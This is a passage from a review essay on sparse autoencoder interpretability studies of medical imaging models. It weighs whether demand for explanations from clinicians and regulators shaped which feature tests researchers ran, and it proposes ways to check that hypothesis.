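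| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Approval, but no specific law | Two pathologists | Yes | Random order | Yes, planted by the researchers |
| *Histoscope*, 2026 | Auditing by experts | – | Two pathologists | – | – | – |
| Witte and colleagues, 2026 | – | – | – | No, retrained after removal | – | Scanner signal, with little harm |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | EU AI Act | Pathologists' outlines | Yes | 20 random sets | No |

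Nine of the ten papers checked names in some way, while four tested dependence. The four exclude Sun et al. and Witte et al., who retrained the classifier after removing features. So the descriptive half of the hypothesis holds in this small group.

There is little evidence here that the demand for explanations caused a change in what researchers test. All six papers with complete rows appeal to trust or clinical use, but only three of them tested dependence, so that shared appeal can't explain why some papers tested it and others didn't.

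The papers do differ in whether they mention regulation, and that difference points the other way. The two that mention it, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Zafeiriou and colleagues, both tested dependence and compared the result with removing other features. This evidence is also weak. If three of six papers test dependence and mentioning regulation is unrelated to that choice, there is still a one in five chance that both papers that mention regulation will be among those three. Both also date from 2026 and concern pathology, so the pattern may only reflect better methods or the suitability of pathology slides for this kind of test.

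### Papers on both sides

Wesp and colleagues offer some of the best support for the hypothesis. They write in their introduction that physicians must justify decisions, detect failure modes and document their reasoning, and in their conclusion they describe a path to systems whose predictions doctors can inspect and trust. But they removed no features from a predictor and used only scans without disease, so they could learn little about a diagnosis or how it might fail.

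Abdulaal and colleagues fit the hypothesis too. Their reader study and redrawn X-rays tested a readable product, not the causes of a diagnosis.

The work of Zafeiriou and colleagues is a real problem for the hypothesis. They write that, to provide the transparency and oversight the AI Act requires, their system lets pathologists check any slide in two ways, by looking at the tissue maps and by seeing how the grade changes when the mapped features are removed. They present the removal test as part of their answer to regulation, which is nearly the opposite of drift.

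The researchers also deliberately kept the 1,979 unnamed features in the grading network so that it would not lose evidence that has not yet been labelled. A team that cared only about recognisable features could have discarded the unnamed ones and shown pathologists a simpler system.

Kim and colleagues list safety, trust and regulatory approval among the obstacles to using pathology models in clinics. They audit a tumour detector and suggest that regulators could use their method for audits too. A demand for explanations can apparently encourage researchers to check a model's internals when they take "explanation" to mean finding out what the model does.

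The demand for explanations may still have a milder effect on good removal tests. Zafeiriou and colleagues started from features with clinical names, so their test could not identify the unnamed features behind the pattern 4 calls that remained after removal. Kim and colleagues ranked features by importance before asking what the leading ones represented. This order makes it much easier to find an influential feature that nobody expected.

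### Other reasons the tests might be missing

Some papers have no suitable prediction to test. Rad-DINO and MedCLIP produce embeddings, and neither Abdulaal and colleagues nor *MedSAE* examined a diagnostic classifier built on them. The lack of a suitable prediction seems to me the best rival explanation for those two papers. It works less well for Wesp and colleagues, who trained classifiers to identify anatomy and could have removed features from those classifiers.

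What researchers test also depends on the labels in their data. Wesp and colleagues measured whether features matched organs because their scans came with organ labels. *MedSAE* used chest X-rays labelled with medical findings. Kim and colleagues needed labelled examples of artefacts to find their tissue-fold features. A public dataset with labels for every drain, fold and blurred area would probably lead to more studies of shortcuts, regardless of what doctors or regulators asked for.

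Expert time is expensive, which helps explain why language models so often judge the feature names. Wesp and colleagues describe their automated measures as scalable substitutes for human annotation. But cost is a poor explanation for missing removal tests, because once a classifier exists, a computer can set features to zero without a pathologist, then repeat this for random features.

Publishing habits could matter more than the demand for explanations. A short conference paper may have room for only one main evaluation, and reviewers can easily understand a table in which the new features beat the old ones. Medical researchers also took much of their method from work on language models. Cunningham and colleagues were already scoring machine-written names for features in that field in 2023, when no doctor or regulator had asked for them. But they also ran removal tests, so borrowed methods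 can't be the whole explanation.

Finally, the language about trust may be little more than convention. Nakka opens by saying that understanding model decisions is essential for clinical adoption, then spends much of the paper on interventions and background features. *MedSAE* mentions trustworthy medical systems mainly in its conclusion. If researchers add such language after deciding what to test, it isn't evidence of why they chose those tests.

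Some medical work starts from a goal other than explanation. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses sparse features to study why a medical model changes its answer when someone rephrases the question. Its researchers chose the layer whose activity best predicted these failures, rather than choosing by clinical familiarity. *Glyph* (2026) combines sparse features from images, reports and laboratory data, and presents the result as a tool for scientific discovery.

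### Known and unknown concepts

Another argument is that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool for mapping named clinical concepts. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues separate tasks by whether the researcher can state the relevant concept beforehand. Checking whether a slide contains cribriform glands starts with a known concept, while finding out what in a set of slides predicts relapse means looking for an unknown one. Every pathologist may already be familiar with the concept that turns up, but it counts as unknown because nobody could have named it as the answer in advance.

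Peng and colleagues think simpler methods have an advantage for known concepts. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an embedding can't contain more information about the input than the embedding itself, so a classifier trained on the embedding has at least as much information to use. In one evaluation with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts in text better than a sparse autoencoder. Prompting and further training were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept, which is unsurprising because developers train these models to follow instructions.

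Sparse autoencoders do better when researchers need a list of candidate hypotheses. In a study of news headlines, researchers trained one on text embeddings, picked the features that predicted reader engagement, and then had a language model describe those features. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the alternatives they tried, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

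Another group studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. A researcher would have been unlikely to think of testing for that feature.

Peng and colleagues add that once a feature has suggested a concept, people can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. For example, after seeing the tube feature in *MedSAE*, a radiologist could mark which X-rays contain tubes and compare a pneumothorax model's accuracy on X-rays with and without tubes. It wouldn't matter much if the feature had missed half of the tubes. A map on a pathologist's screen doesn't have this safeguard, because the pathologist relies on the feature every time.

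The prostate system is a partial exception to the claim about known concepts. Zafeiriou and colleagues compared their cribriform map with a network trained directly on the original embeddings and the same pathologists' labels. On images from another hospital, the map's AUROC was 0.849 and the network's was 0.822. The intervals are wide (0.723 to 0.984 for the map), so this doesn't show that the map is better, but the map shows no sign of the expected disadvantage. However, the map's features had been trained on those labels, which makes them closer to an ordinary detector than to features an autoencoder finds by itself.

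Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results for known concepts are increasingly good, and that some researchers consider those problems more important. They often are in a hospital, where developers already know to worry about drains, scanners and skin tone, and can check for these without a sparse autoencoder if they have the labels. Most of the evidence that sparse autoencoders can discover unknown concepts also comes from text, and any discovery needs confirmation on fresh data.

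Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of task. In one experiment, they raised the values of ten features already identified with lymphocytes in images from 76 patients with breast cancer, and a survival model predicted lower risk. The result gives some information about the survival model, but they had chosen the concept beforehand. They found the link between hobnailing and *EGFR* mutations by ranking features without choosing a concept first.

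A strict clinical filter would probably have lost that result, because keeping only features that matched known signs of an *EGFR* mutation would have removed hobnailing before the researchers tested it. A filter based on diagnosis would also discard useful tissue patterns. *Histoscope* found that pathologists recognised most of the features its class-based score had rejected. Tissue folds belong to no diagnosis, so such a filter would remove them too. Developers may want to hide features like these from doctors, but they should keep them for their own tests.

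### What would show that demand was the cause?

A good start would be a larger comparison in which two people independently classify every medical sparse-autoencoder paper by its stated purpose and its tests, and do the same for papers on ordinary photographs from the same years and similar conferences. If demand for explanations suppresses tests of dependence, such tests should be rarer in the medical papers, even among those with a classifier to examine.

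Comparing papers from before and after a rule took effect would give stronger evidence, but there is hardly any medical work with sparse autoencoders from before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Abdulaal and colleagues published the earliest paper in the table that October. The Act's main duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, so researchers have time to collect a baseline.

They would also need a comparison group. Suppose that between 2027 and 2029 the share of papers with a dependence test falls from 30% to 20% among teams developing products for the EU, and rises from 30% to 40% among other teams. The difference in trends is

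$$(20 - 30) - (40 - 30) = -20 \text{ percentage points}$$

This would support the hypothesis if the two groups had followed similar trends before the rule. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect because some developers would have prepared years early, and many outside Europe would still want to sell there.

Developers' regulatory files could show more directly whether requests for explanations change what developers test. A file might contain a notified body's request for more readable output, followed by a revised plan that replaced a removal test with a feature map. It might instead show that the company ran extensive removal tests but never published them, which would suggest that the change was only in what was published. Most of these files are confidential. Grant applications and early study plans may be easier to obtain, and would show whether researchers had planned to test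 dependence before anyone asked them for an explanation.
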